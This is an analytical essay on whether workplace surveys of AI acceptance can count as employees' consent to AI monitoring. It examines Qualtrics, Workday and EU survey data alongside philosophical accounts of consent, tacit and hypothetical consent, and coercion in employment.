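# Whether workplace surveys of AI acceptance show meaningful consent

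## Surveys of AI acceptance at work and the claim built on them

Workplace surveys of AI acceptance ask people how they feel about software that watches, scores or directs employees. Employers, software vendors and polling organisations run them, and the results usually reach the public as a single percentage of workers who are "comfortable" with such a system, "open" to it or "okay with" it. Acceptance here means a favourable or tolerant attitude to a system, or an intention to use it, that someone reports in a survey. Consent is an act by which a person permits another to do what would otherwise wrong that person. An employer who cites a high acceptance figure to defend a new system treats reported attitudes as permission, and so claims legitimacy. Legitimacy is the standing to impose the system on people, which is different from the system being useful or popular.

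### What the systems do and how common they are

An AI oversight system is software that uses AI to watch, score or direct workers. (In writing on AI safety, "oversight" usually means people supervising AI instead.) Activity loggers record which applications an employee has open, how much they type and how long they sit idle. Call-scoring software transcribes conversations in a call centre and grades each one against a checklist, where a supervisor might once have listened to a handful. Location trackers follow drivers or warehouse staff through a phone or handheld scanner. Automated appraisal turns records like these into a rating of the person. The consequences for workers can be serious. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) describe algorithms that allocate tasks, set shifts, influence pay and recommend disciplinary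 measures.

On 14 October 2026 the European Commission published a Flash Eurobarometer, a quick poll, of small and medium-sized companies and "mid-caps", the next size up. *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that 42% of these firms already used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to. Algorithmic management is the Commission's term for digital systems that help managers organise staff or decide about tasks, schedules, performance and staffing. The term includes tools that only make recommendations and tools that do not use AI. The 42% is a poor measure of how many firms use AI oversight systems because it includes firms whose only AI is a customer-service chatbot. Customer service was the most common use, at 47%, compared with 36% for monitoring performance and productivity and 30% for logistics, planning and staff scheduling.

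EUbusiness gives the 36% figure for performance monitoring as a share of all the firms interviewed. The Brussels Times, in *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026), gives it as a share of the firms that already use AI tools. The Brussels Times must be closer to the truth, because 47% of all firms cannot use AI for customer service if only 42% use it at all. On that reading, about 15% of the surveyed firms (36% of 42%) use AI to monitor performance.

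Three-quarters of the firms also believed that AI and algorithmic management would improve job quality, although 49% did not trust such systems for decisions about staff. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, uses employees' answers from 2024 instead. Of these employees, 19% had a computer program monitoring their performance, 18% had one allocating their tasks and 10% had one setting their hours. Employees under such systems reported higher demands and more strain than others did, and performance monitoring had the most consistent link with poor health and well-being. Strained jobs may simply attract more monitoring, but the correlation still fits badly with the employers' optimism.

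Surveillance is much heavier on online labour platforms, where people find remote work through an app or website. According to WageIndicator's *Algorithmic control shapes platform work* (2026), three-quarters of platform workers in another European survey reported constant time tracking, two-thirds reported monitoring of their communications and half reported surveillance of their screens.

### Who asks, who pays and who reads the answers

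Public opinion polls sample the general population. Governments, foundations or media organisations usually pay for them, and officials, journalists and researchers read them. In February 2025 the European Commission published a poll on AI and work under the title *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence in the workplace*. More than 60% of respondents took a positive view of robots and AI at work, and 84% thought that AI needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The European Trade Union Confederation, which campaigns for an EU law on AI at work, presented the same poll of 26,000 people as *EU poll shows huge support for AI at work directive*. It led with other answers, such as the 72% who thought it important to have rules limiting the automated monitoring of employees. Both bodies quoted the poll accurately, since people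 can like AI at work in general and still want limits on its use to monitor staff. Pew Research Center similarly found that most Americans opposed using AI to track workers' movements.

A poll of this kind is a reasonable guide to what voters might tolerate in a law, but it is weak evidence of consent. Its respondents include people with no employer, and it asks about AI in general rather than the system a particular manager wants to install.

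Vendor and consultancy surveys come from companies that sell workplace software or advice about it. The company pays for the survey, chooses the questions and writes the press release, with human resources (HR) managers and journalists in mind. Respondents typically come from a commercial panel, so they work for many different employers. These surveys supply many of the figures in circulation about monitoring, and the Qualtrics and Workday surveys below are examples.

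Of these surveys, only an employer's own staff survey can be used to ask workers about the particular system that will oversee them. The employer pays for it, often runs it on a vendor's software, and management reads the results. Employers are running such surveys more often. Qualtrics reported in *The 5 employee experience trends redefining work in 2025* that 48% of employees are asked for feedback more than once a year, up from 35% a year earlier. It is less clear whether employers act on the answers. In an earlier Qualtrics survey, reported by Personnel Today, 86% of leaders thought they responded to feedback effectively, while 48% of employees thought their organisation responded.

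If any survey could show consent, it would be the employer's own, because it reaches the affected workers and can name the AI system in question. But the managers who decide those workers' pay and promotion see the answers, a problem an anonymous national poll does not have.

### The Qualtrics survey of 2024

Qualtrics, an American company, sells software that organisations use to survey their customers and staff. In March 2024 it surveyed 100 HR leaders and 1,000 people with desk jobs, spread across seven countries in Europe, North America and the Asia-Pacific region, about "passive listening". This means using AI to analyse the text and data that employees produce at work, such as emails, chat messages, IT tickets and meeting invitations, to detect things like burnout or disengagement.

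The most relevant question asked what respondents would do. *A surprisingly high number of workers say they're okay with their employer* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024), published in Fortune, reports that Qualtrics asked whether they would "voluntarily give their company access" to the text of their work emails and chat messages, so that it could find and fix problems in employees' experience of work. Qualtrics's *Employee listening in the age of intelligence* (2024) words the question slightly differently, asking whether employees would voluntarily opt into a listening programme that used such text. Either way, 43% answered "probably yes" or "definitely yes".

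Qualtrics' *Building an ethical and effective passive employee listening program* (2024) gives the rest of the breakdown. Thirty percent answered "probably yes", which leaves about 13% who gave a definite yes. Another 29% were unsure, 15% said probably not and 12% said definitely not. About as many people gave a definite yes as a definite no, and nearly three-quarters of the sample gave an answer in between.

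Fortune's headline called this "a surprisingly high number" of workers who were "okay with" their employer listening in. Qualtrics went further in its press release, *Research: As AI Increases in the Workplace, Employees Are Open to Their Employers Listening* (2024), which said three-quarters of employees were open to the practice. It based this on the finding that only 27% said they would probably or definitely not opt in, which means it counted everyone who was unsure as open. That is a defensible use of the word "open", since someone who is unsure might agree, but as a count of people who have agreed, the figure is thirty points too high.

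The trade press also introduced errors. Qualtrics reported that 55% of employees who trusted their senior leaders would share their data, while 53% of those who did not trust them would refuse. HCAMag's *'Passive listening'* printed the numbers as "55% vs. 53%", as if most employees in both groups would share their data and trust hardly mattered.

Other questions in the same survey drew higher numbers. When Qualtrics asked about particular sources, 64% of people were comfortable with the analysis of their emails and 72% with the analysis of text from work processes such as IT tickets. Yet only 43% would volunteer for a programme that used their emails and messages. This gap of about twenty points, in the vendor's own data, is some of the best evidence in the survey that being comfortable with email analysis is different from being willing to sign up for it.

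Willingness to opt in varied more with rank than with any other factor Qualtrics tested, including age, country and length of service. Among C-suite executives, 71% would probably or definitely opt in, compared with 27% of individual contributors, the staff who manage nobody. Only 5% of individual contributors would definitely opt in. Qualtrics reported that 37% of employees at the lower levels of the organisation were unsure. If that figure applies to individual contributors, about 36% of them would probably or definitely not opt in, which is more than would. The people most likely to be monitored were the least willing to volunteer for it, a difference that the overall average of 43% does not show.

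Two features of the question limit what even a sincere "definitely yes" could permit. First, it described a mild system. Benjamin Granger, Qualtrics's chief workplace psychologist, told Fortune that passive listening uses anonymous data that nobody can trace to one employee, and Qualtrics advises employers not to use the data for individual evaluation or discipline. Agreeing to that is not agreeing to call scoring or automated appraisal, which are designed to assess individuals. Second, the question contained the word "voluntarily", so respondents were imagining a programme they could decline to join. An employer who cites their answers while switching the system on for everybody is relying on agreement to different terms.

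### The Workday survey of 2025

Workday sells software for managing staff, finances and, increasingly, AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. Workday (2025) reported that 75% of workers were comfortable teaming up with AI agents, 30% were comfortable with an agent managing them, and 24% were comfortable with agents working in the background without human knowledge. The slogan was that AI agents are here, "but don't call them boss".

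The "workers" were 2,950 full-time decision-makers and software implementation leaders, whom Workday paid Hanover Research to survey in May and June 2025. TechRadar's *Don't call AI agents boss* called them workers, as Workday had. UNLEASH's *7 in 10 leaders think agentic AI will drive financial success* (2025) more accurately called them leaders. Since the Qualtrics data show that executives are far keener on such systems than their staff, the 30% figure may well overstate acceptance of an AI manager. The wording is also inconsistent in Workday's release for Malaysia, *Sharp Contrast Revealed* (2025), where 23% of Malaysian workers are "comfortable being managed" by an AI agent in the text but "would accept an AI manager" in the headline.

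The Workday result also poses a problem for anyone who uses survey figures to legitimize deploying AI. If an employer may deploy AI colleagues because 75% of respondents are comfortable with them, then it ought not to deploy AI managers, since only 30% are comfortable with those. An employer who cites the higher figure and installs an AI manager anyway is treating the survey as permission only when the result is convenient.

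### From a percentage to permission

Qualtrics does not claim that its survey amounts to consent, and it tells employers to be open about what they collect and to let staff opt out. But its explanation of the results blurs comfort with consent, and treats employees' knowledge that their employer can see their data as agreement to its being analysed. To explain why people are more comfortable with the analysis of work systems than of social media, Qualtrics wrote that employees are "more likely to consent" to analysis of work systems because they already behave knowing that such information is visible. It added that there is "no such agreement" in private spaces.

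Spelled out, the reasoning that takes an employer from a survey to a deployment runs as follows.

1. The answers report what workers think.
2. To report acceptance of a system is to consent to it.
3. The consent is free: workers could have refused without an unacceptable penalty.
4. The consent is informed and specific: workers knew what the system does and were agreeing to that system, for that use.
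5. The consent holds for everyone in the workplace, including those who said no and those who said nothing.

Therefore, it is legitimate to deploy the system.

The premises can fail separately. Workers may answer honestly (premise 1) without giving permission, if liking a system is not a way of agreeing to it (premise 2). A worker can tick "acceptable" with full knowledge of the software but no realistic chance of saying no, so that premise 4 holds and premise 3 fails. The argument needs all five premises, so an employer cannot make up for a weakness in one by gathering more evidence for another. For example, a larger sample helps with the accuracy of the answers but does not make workers any freer to refuse.

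Even if the argument fails, the deployment may still be legitimate. An employer might have another ground for it, such as a legal duty to record calls or an agreement with elected staff representatives. It might also use the survey more modestly, as evidence of what bothers people and what they would want changed. The Qualtrics data are useful for this. Among respondents who were unsure or unwilling, 55% said they would be more likely to opt in if they knew why the company was collecting the data and how it would use them, and 44% said the same of a right to leave later.

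A hypothetical firm with 1,000 staff plans to install software that logs their activity and scores their calls. It sends everyone a survey asking whether they find the system acceptable. Of the 600 who answer, 420 say it is acceptable and 180 say it is not. Management announces that 70% of staff accept the system, but that is the share of those who answered. The 420 who said it was acceptable are 42% of the whole workforce.

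Nobody knows what the 400 silent employees think. If all of them dislike the system, acceptance across the firm is 42%, and if all of them are content, it is 82%. If they divide exactly as the others did, which is a generous assumption for management, 280 of them find the system acceptable, 120 do not, and the 70% figure is accurate for the whole firm. Even then, 300 people object to software that will score them anyway, and 120 of them have never told anyone.

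## How accepting differs from consenting

Suppose all 1,000 employees had answered the firm's survey and ticked "acceptable". Management would still need premise 2, the claim that reporting acceptance of a system amounts to consenting to it, before it could say that anyone had agreed to the activity logging and the call scoring. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what consent is, mostly with medicine and sex in mind, and what they describe is very different from ticking a box on a staff survey.

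### What consent does

Renzo (2022) begins *Defective Normative Powers* with someone who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. Until the friend says yes, the traveller has a duty to the friend not to take the car. The friend's answer temporarily removes that duty, so the traveller may take the car without wronging the friend. Dougherty (2021) calls this permissive consent in the encyclopedia article *Consent*.

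Consent of this kind has an addressee. The owner released the traveller, and a stranger who overheard them may not take the car instead. It also covers something definite, a trip to the airport rather than a month in Spain. The owner can take it back, and if the traveller keeps driving after that, he wrongs her. And it is entirely up to her. *The Scope of Consent*, a philosophical paper on how much a given consent permits, calls it "radically discretionary", since a person may consent for good reasons or bad ones, on a whim, or to impress her boss. (Whether someone who needs to impress her boss is free to refuse is a question about premise 3.)

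Consent removes the wrong of acting without permission, but the act may still be wrong for other reasons. Borrowing a car with the owner's permission may still be a bad thing to do, as Renzo points out, if the owner's family badly needs it that week. Similarly, an employee who consented to call scoring could not complain that the firm scored her without permission, but she could still complain that the scores were inaccurate or that her manager used them to humiliate people.

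Approving of something does not give anyone permission to do it to you. Someone can admire blood donation and decline to give blood this afternoon, and a nurse who drew her blood anyway would be assaulting her. A patient can also dread chemotherapy and still sign the consent form. At work, an engineer might think call scoring is a fair way to run a call centre but refuse to let anyone score his own calls. A call handler might think the software is silly but agree to it because the firm offers her two days a week at home in return. A survey on whether the system is acceptable would record the engineer as a yes and the call handler as a no, although only the call handler has given permission.

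### A state of mind or a communicated act

Philosophers disagree about what consent requires. On the mental-state view, a person consents by forming a certain attitude, such as inwardly waiving her claim that another person not do something. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, hold that consent is the attitude itself and can exist without anyone else knowing. Telling the other person lets him know where he stands, but the permission already exists by then. On the behavioural view, there is no permission until she has communicated it, or at least tried to.

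Much of the argument over whether consent must be communicated has relied on analogy. Dougherty has argued that consent is the mirror image of promising, because a promise creates a duty and consent removes one. Since a promise must be communicated, he expects that consent must be too. Defenders of the view that consent is a mental state prefer to compare it with abandoning property, which they think a person can do without telling anyone. Renzo objects that both sides assume the answer when they choose their analogy. Anyone who models consent on promising, for example, has already decided that it must be communicated.

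Renzo reports, and then disputes, a better argument for the behavioural view from Victor Tadros. Tadros argues that a duty excludes an option from a person's deliberation about what to do, and that consent makes the option available to that person again. Nobody can intend to change another person's deliberation while intending to keep the change secret from them, so consent requires at least an attempt to tell them.

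Renzo answers with a story about a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son goes to take money from the father's car. The father cannot reach him and does not want him to become a thief, so he mentally waives his claim to the money. Renzo thinks that the father has consented and that the son has therefore not stolen, though the son has still wronged his father because trying to take the money without asking was disrespectful. Renzo admits that not everyone will share this reading. It rests on the idea that the power to consent exists to give people control over whether others wrong them, which would mean the father ought to have that power even when he cannot speak to his son.

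A survey answer communicates something and has some state of mind behind it, so it might seem to count as consent whether consent is an act of communication or a state of mind.

On the behavioural view, the problem is what the tick communicates. Joseph Raz's strict 1986 definition, quoted on the web page *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, counts behaviour as consent only if the person believes that it will change someone else's "normative situation" (roughly, that person's rights and duties), that it will do so because she acts with that belief, and that observers will understand it that way. An employee who ticks "acceptable" on a staff survey believes that she is giving her opinion, not giving up her right to object. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets a deliberately lower bar, requiring only that a person understand that she is consenting, how to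 give or refuse consent, and what she is consenting to. The firm's respondents fail the first condition because nobody told them that they were consenting, let alone how to refuse.

The mental-state view is more favorable to the employer, because it allows that some of the 420 people who ticked "acceptable" may have consented in their minds. But on this view, consenting means waiving a claim, which is different from having a good opinion of the system. "Acceptable" can mean welcome, tolerable, no worse than the last system, fine for the sales team, or inevitable. An employee has consented only if she has given up her own claim that the firm not log her. The firm never asked about that, so no one knows how many of the 420 consented.

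Renzo's position falls between the two. Full consent requires the consenting person to have the right state of mind and the other party to be sensitive to it, even if she has not communicated it. Without that sensitivity, the consent is defective. It removes the main wrong, but the other party still owes her something, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation. Suppose an employee privately does not mind the logger and has waived any objection to it, but the firm would have logged her whatever she thought. The firm is then in much the same position as the son at the car. On Renzo's account, it wrongs her by not caring whether she minded, though not by logging her.

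### Permission from nobody in particular

Even if all 420 ticks count as consent, the firm does not know which employees gave it, because the survey is anonymous, as a staff survey should be if management wants frank answers. If the firm switches the logger on for an employee chosen at random, the chance that she consented is 42%.

If management replies that it doesn't need names because it will monitor everyone, it is no longer appealing to consent. The 180 people who said the system was unacceptable get the same software on the same day as the 420 who said it was acceptable, and so do the 400 who said nothing. A good way to tell whether an employer is treating answers as consent is to look at what happens to the people who say no. If a refusal changes nothing about what the employer does, it is hard to see how a "yes" could have given it permission.

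Employees cannot withdraw their anonymous survey answers either. A call handler might tick "acceptable" in March, before the software starts in June, and change her mind by August after learning that it marks her down for silence on the line while she looks up a customer's file. If she had signed an agreement, she could revoke it, and the firm would have to stop scoring her or find some other ground for doing so. With only a survey answer, she can complain to her manager, but the firm's 70% acceptance figure won't change, and management can go on quoting it until the next survey.

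Putting names on the survey answers would not turn them into consent. The firm would learn who finds the system acceptable, which is still an opinion, and it would probably get less candid answers. To obtain consent, it would need an opt-in form stating that the employee permits the firm to log certain activity for a certain purpose, that the firm will not log anyone who declines, and that the employee can withdraw permission by telling a particular person.

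The Qualtrics question about volunteering for passive listening comes closer to a consent form than most survey questions do, because it asked people what they would do. But even a "definitely yes" only predicted that the respondent would consent, and it was given to Qualtrics, about a programme that the respondent's own employer might never set up. Similarly, a person who says she would probably lend a friend her car has not yet lent it, and she can still say no on the day without breaking her word.

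### What researchers mean by "acceptance"

The term "acceptance" comes from information systems research, which studied why staff used some software and not other software. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) developed two short questionnaires to measure how far people believed that a system would improve their job performance and that using it would be free of effort. Davis tested them on 152 users of four programs. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program in one study, and at 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use it in another. The correlations for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. "Acceptance" here meant using the program or expecting to use it.

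This work became the technology acceptance model, and rival models followed. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared eight of these models and merged them into one. They followed 215 employees at four organisations over the six months after each organisation introduced new software. They measured intention by asking people how far they agreed that they intended, predicted and planned to use the system in the coming months. They measured use by the time each person spent on the system, as recorded in its logs.

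In two of the organisations, employees could choose whether to use the new software. In the other two, bank analysts had to evaluate accounts with a new portfolio tool, and accountants in a public administration had to keep the books in a new accounting system. Venkatesh and colleagues also asked everyone to rate how voluntary the use was, from 1 to 7. The average was about 6.5 where people had a choice and 1.5 where they had none, so the employees knew which situation they were in. The original technology acceptance model did not include voluntariness. The merged model includes it as a separate variable, alongside experience, age and gender.

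The results of that study make it harder to read acceptance as agreement. After accounting for the other predictors, Venkatesh and colleagues found that whether use was voluntary had almost no direct effect on how strongly people said they intended to use the system. The coefficient over the whole study was 0.02, compared with 0.53 for expected usefulness. The groups were small, at 119 and 96 people, but the result makes sense. An accountant who must keep the books in a system intends to do so, and she can sincerely give that item the top score whether or not anyone asked for her agreement.

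Voluntariness did affect the reasons behind people's intentions. When use was compulsory, people's intentions depended partly on what their managers and other important people thought, at least in the first months. This influence was absent when use was optional. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute the difference to compliance, which is strongest when those exerting the influence can reward or punish. One of their standard predictors of acceptance includes the statement that using the system will improve one's chances of a pay rise. That is a sensible thing to ask when predicting use, but someone checking whether consent was free would treat agreement as a warning.

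Most of the earlier tests, including all four comparisons of the models, took place where people could choose whether to use the system, and Venkatesh and colleagues advise caution in applying those results to compulsory systems. *Do I really have to?* (Brown, Massey and colleagues, 2002) tested the models in a bank where use was mandatory and found that the relationships between the variables differed. So there is less evidence that this kind of questionnaire even predicts use when a vendor applies it to compulsory monitoring software.

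Technology acceptance models are about tools that a person operates. A call handler does not operate call-scoring software. Her manager uses it, and it scores her calls whatever she intends, so she cannot sensibly answer an item such as "I intend to use the system". A questionnaire about AI oversight has to ask about comfort or tolerance instead, and those are attitudes to what somebody else does. Consent is also about what somebody else does, which may be why it is easily confused with these attitudes. But the original research measured intentions because they predict the respondent's own behaviour, and nobody designed it to settle what an employer may do to her.

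### Going along with it

Instead of using a survey, an employer could point to workers' conduct, since it told everyone about the logger and nobody resigned. *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent To Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the prevalent approach to monitoring at work, in which employers accept "tacit compliance" and do not seek meaningful consent.

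Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that only a person's own consent could subject him to a government. He used the idea of tacit consent to explain why people who had never explicitly agreed were still bound by the law. In his view, anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory consents to obey its laws while he does so, whether he owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or merely travels on the highway. A workplace log-in notice saying that anyone who continues agrees to monitoring likewise treats continuing as consent.

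Even for Locke, tacit consent alone obliged a person to obey a country's laws only while he enjoyed land there, and he could leave and join another commonwealth. Living quietly under those laws did not make him a member, because membership required an express promise. An employer relying on Locke could therefore claim at most that employees must follow the monitoring rules while they work there, not that they have agreed to the system in any fuller sense.

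The Scottish philosopher David Hume attacked the idea of tacit consent in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). In its best-known comparison, he wrote that saying a poor labourer consents to his government by not emigrating is like saying a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, though others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. The comparison is mostly about pressure, because it shows how hard it can be to leave. Two of Hume's other points are more relevant to whether there was any consent in the first place.

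Accepting a policy differs from consenting to it partly because implied consent can exist only where a person thinks the matter depends on his choice. If he believes he must obey anyway, his obeying cannot express a choice. Most employees who read that their firm will start logging activity on Monday take this as an announcement rather than a request, and they are usually right. Hume made the same point about the English Revolution of 1688, when, by his account, a majority of seven hundred men settled the succession for nearly ten million people. He did not doubt that most of the ten million "acquiesced willingly", but he objected that nobody had left the matter to their choice.

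Hume also argues that quiet obedience looks the same whoever is in charge. He imagines people who detest a usurper but obey him for ten years without daring to complain, then rejoice when the lawful prince returns. If living quietly under a ruler is tacit consent, they consented to both men equally. The 400 employees who ignored the firm's survey are quiet in this way. Contented and resentful staff both keep answering the phones, so doing so is poor evidence of how they feel.

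Silence can amount to consent under the right conditions. If a chair announces that the meeting will move to Tuesday unless somebody objects by noon, and nobody does, it is fair to say that everyone agreed, because they knew silence would count, they had time to speak, and any of them could have stopped the move by objecting. Raz's example of a park shows what goes wrong without those conditions. A notice at the gate says that everyone who enters must follow the rules, but people go in to enjoy the park and seldom to take on an obligation. They may well have to follow the rules, though for some reason other than their consent.

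Hume accepted one good example of tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws. The closest workplace equivalent is a recruit who learns at the interview that the firm scores every call, has another offer, and still takes the job. Her acceptance of the job comes close to consent to the scoring. An employee who has worked there for eleven years when the employer installs the same software is much closer to Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and cannot leave without drowning. Employers who say that staff "knew what they were signing up for" often have the recruit in mind, but an acceptance survey before a rollout mostly reaches existing employees.

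### What people would have agreed to

A more careful employer might concede all of this but say that staff would have consented if asked. Political philosophers take appeals to hypothetical consent seriously. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) describes the social-contract tradition as an approach to justification "based on the idea of rational agreement", and many modern versions of it concern agreements that nobody ever made. In the best-known example, John Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

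Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting does not know its value and would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday she discovers that it is valuable. Nobody can make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that she would have agreed on Monday. The call handler who learned in August how the software treats silence on the line is in the same position. The firm cannot enforce anything against her on the ground that she would have agreed in March.

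Dworkin thought such thought experiments could be useful. The features of a rule that would lead reasonable people to agree to it may be good reasons for the rule. But those reasons justify the rule, and imagining the agreement is a way to find them. An employer who says staff would agree to call scoring because it is fairer than a supervisor's memory of three calls should simply argue that it is fairer.

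Hypothetical consent sometimes seems to matter in its own right. Surgeons operate on an unconscious accident victim partly because she would want them to, and if they know that she would refuse a transfusion on religious grounds, that counts heavily against giving one. Enoch defends this intuition in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017) by separating two concerns that are both called autonomy: sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation, which is living in line with what one deeply cares about. What the patient would have wanted bears on nonalienation, since a treatment she would have rejected makes her life less her own, but it cannot give her sovereignty because she made no decision about the treatment.

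Enoch's distinction partly supports the employer. If a survey shows that a system fits what staff care about in their work, that counts in its favour, just as offending their sense of the job counts against it. But much of what employees object to in monitoring is that someone else decides who reads their messages and listens to their calls, which is a complaint about sovereignty. The accident victim is also a poor model for a workforce. Surgeons rely on what she would have said because she cannot say anything, whereas employees who can answer a survey can also be asked for their consent.

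### A survey as evidence

The employer's best argument is that survey answers are good evidence that most people would consent, or that the system wrongs very few of them, and that this is enough to go ahead. This argument does not depend on treating a survey answer as consent.

A signed form is evidence of consent, but the consent still stands if the form burns. A survey could also supply such evidence. If the firm asked staff whether they had signed the monitoring agreement last spring and 900 said yes, that would be strong evidence that about 900 people had consented. An acceptance survey does not refer to any such earlier act. It provides evidence, of varying quality, of how people would respond if the firm asked for their consent. In the Qualtrics survey, only about two-thirds as many people would volunteer for email analysis as were comfortable with it. If the firm's 420 accepting employees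 shrank in the same proportion, about 280 of the 1,000 would sign up. That is a rough guess from a different population, but it suggests how much a comfort figure could overstate willingness.

The claim that the system wrongs few people is most persuasive on the mental-state view, which treats consent as just an attitude. If that view is right, and a survey reliably showed that 98% of a workforce had waived any claim against the system, then the system would wrong at most 2% of them in this respect. That would count strongly in the system's favour morally, even though nobody had signed anything. The survey result should carry some weight on other views too, because monitoring people who do not mind it is less bad than monitoring people who hate it.

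Even if every tick for "acceptable" were a waiver, the system at the firm of 1,000 would wrong at least the 180 employees who said no. If none of the silent employees had waived their claims, it would wrong 580. An employer who defends the rollout by treating ticks as waivers therefore concedes that it wrongs between 180 and 580 people.

Even much better survey evidence would not remove the need to ask each person. A surgeon may know that 95% of patients with a certain condition choose to have the operation, but she still asks the patient in front of her. She can predict the answer, but the patient has a right to decide, including the right to refuse. The employer can ask too. If management believes that 95% of its staff would agree to the logger, it should expect about 50 refusals when it asks them all, and if it expects many more, it doubts the survey result.

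Asking each employee for consent does not work for every system. A camera in a shared room cannot film only the people who agreed to it, and a system for catching expenses fraud is useless if people committing fraud can opt out. In such cases an employer may have good reasons to override individual refusals, but it needs to give those reasons or show that someone with authority to speak for the whole workforce has agreed. If the fraud system is justified because it protects the company's money, it would still be justified if only 30% of staff found it acceptable.

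## Whether an employee is free to refuse

Suppose the firm of 1,000 replaces its survey with a consent form for each employee. The form explains what the software logs, how it scores calls and who reads the scores. A covering letter says the firm will dismiss anyone who does not sign. A call handler with eleven years' service reads both and signs. Her signature is an act of consent, so the employer has dealt with premise 2, but not with premise 3, which requires that she could have refused without an unacceptable penalty.

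Nearly everyone who writes about consent agrees that a coerced yes gives no permission, as when someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint. It is harder to say whether "accept monitoring or leave" is more like the robber's demand or like ordinary bargaining, where people routinely say "take it or leave it" without being accused of coercion.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

The usual starting point is *Coercion* (1969), an essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. He argued that coercion normally involves a threat, and that threats differ from offers in how their consequences compare with a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. A robber who makes his victim choose between his wallet and his life is making a threat, because the victim would otherwise have kept both. A grocer who asks two pounds for a loaf is making an offer, because a customer who refuses is left where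 she was.

When the firm tells a recruit to "accept monitoring or look elsewhere", it makes her an offer, because refusing leaves her where she would have been without the proposal, with no job there. When it tells the call handler the same thing, it threatens her, because without the letter she would have kept working without being monitored, and if she refuses she loses her job.

This treats the baseline as whatever would probably have happened, but Nozick saw that this can give absurd results. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and then proposes to skip a beating if the slave does a certain task. The proposal is an offer compared with an ordinary morning, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings at all. So Nozick used the "normal and expected" course of events as his baseline, where "expected" covers both what people would predict and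 what morality demands. He tentatively suggested that when the two differ, we should use whichever the person receiving the proposal prefers. On that suggestion, the firm has threatened the call handler even if it had every right to dismiss her, because she would prefer the predicted course of events, in which she keeps her job unmonitored.

Nozick thought that a threat coerces someone only if they give in at least partly because of it. If the call handler would have signed gladly without the covering letter, the firm threatened her but did not coerce her.

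David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) is more useful for thinking about the recruit, because he argued that offers can be coercive too. He wanted a test that did not require first settling what workers have a right to. In his example, a factory owner kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island where all the jobs are worse than those at home, and the next day offers him a job there as the alternative to starving. The job improves the man's position, so the proposal is an offer. Zimmerman thought it coercive because the owner is keeping the man from returning to the mainland, which he would strongly prefer. If another factory owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, made the same proposal, Zimmerman would call it exploitation but not coercion.

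It therefore matters why a recruit who must accept call scoring has no better option. If every call centre in town scores calls and this firm did nothing to bring that about, its offer is not coercive. The firm is closer to the kidnapper if it has agreed with its rivals not to hire one another's staff, or if it enforces non-compete clauses against former employees. In 2015 Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel reached a $415 million settlement of a claim that they had agreed not to poach one another's engineers.

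Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) draws on how courts decide whether a contract made under pressure is binding. Wertheimer concluded that a person is coerced into agreeing only if she has no reasonable alternative and the other party's proposal is wrongful. He judged wrongfulness against a moralised baseline, on which an employer threatens someone only if refusing would leave her worse off than she has a right to be.

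With this baseline, a lot depends on the rules about dismissal. In most of the United States employment is "at will", so an employer may dismiss someone for no reason or for any reason the law does not forbid. If that legal rule also describes the employer's moral rights, the call handler has no right to her job next month, and the firm is offering her continued work on new terms. She may have no savings and no other job, but that does not change Wertheimer's verdict, because he requires a wrongful proposal as well as the lack of an alternative. In much of Europe an employer needs a good reason to dismiss. There the call handler has a right to keep her job until such a reason arises, so a letter threatening to end it is wrongful unless refusing call scoring is itself a good reason.

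| Baseline | Recruit | Existing employee, dismissal at will | Existing employee, dismissal needs a good reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick, using what would probably have happened | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| Zimmerman | Offer, and coercive if this employer has blocked her better options | Threat | Threat |
| Wertheimer | Offer | Offer, if the employer's moral rights match its legal ones | Threat, unless refusing monitoring is a good reason to dismiss |

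The condition in Wertheimer's middle case is a substantial one, because at-will employment is a legal rule and his baseline is about moral rights. Someone who thinks that eleven years of good work give the call handler a moral claim to fair treatment will see a threat in the letter, whatever Ohio law allows.

Where dismissal needs a good reason, the moralised baseline causes a further problem for an employer who hopes that consent will justify the system. Whether the call handler's signature is valid depends on whether the firm may dismiss people for refusing call scoring, which depends mostly on whether it may require call scoring in the first place. If it may, it hardly needs her signature, and if it may not, it got her signature by a wrongful threat. At-will employers avoid this problem, because someone who needs permission to do something can still be entitled to part ways with people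 who refuse to give it.

### Consent that fails without a threat

Some philosophers think a choice can be involuntary even without a threat. Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is involuntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, no matter who or what removed the alternatives. In one of her examples, a woman lives in a city in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave but stays because she would die on the way out, so she does not stay voluntarily, although nobody is threatening her. In another, a woman lives in a city surrounded by an electrified fence but stays voluntarily, because she has everything she wants there and no wish to leave.

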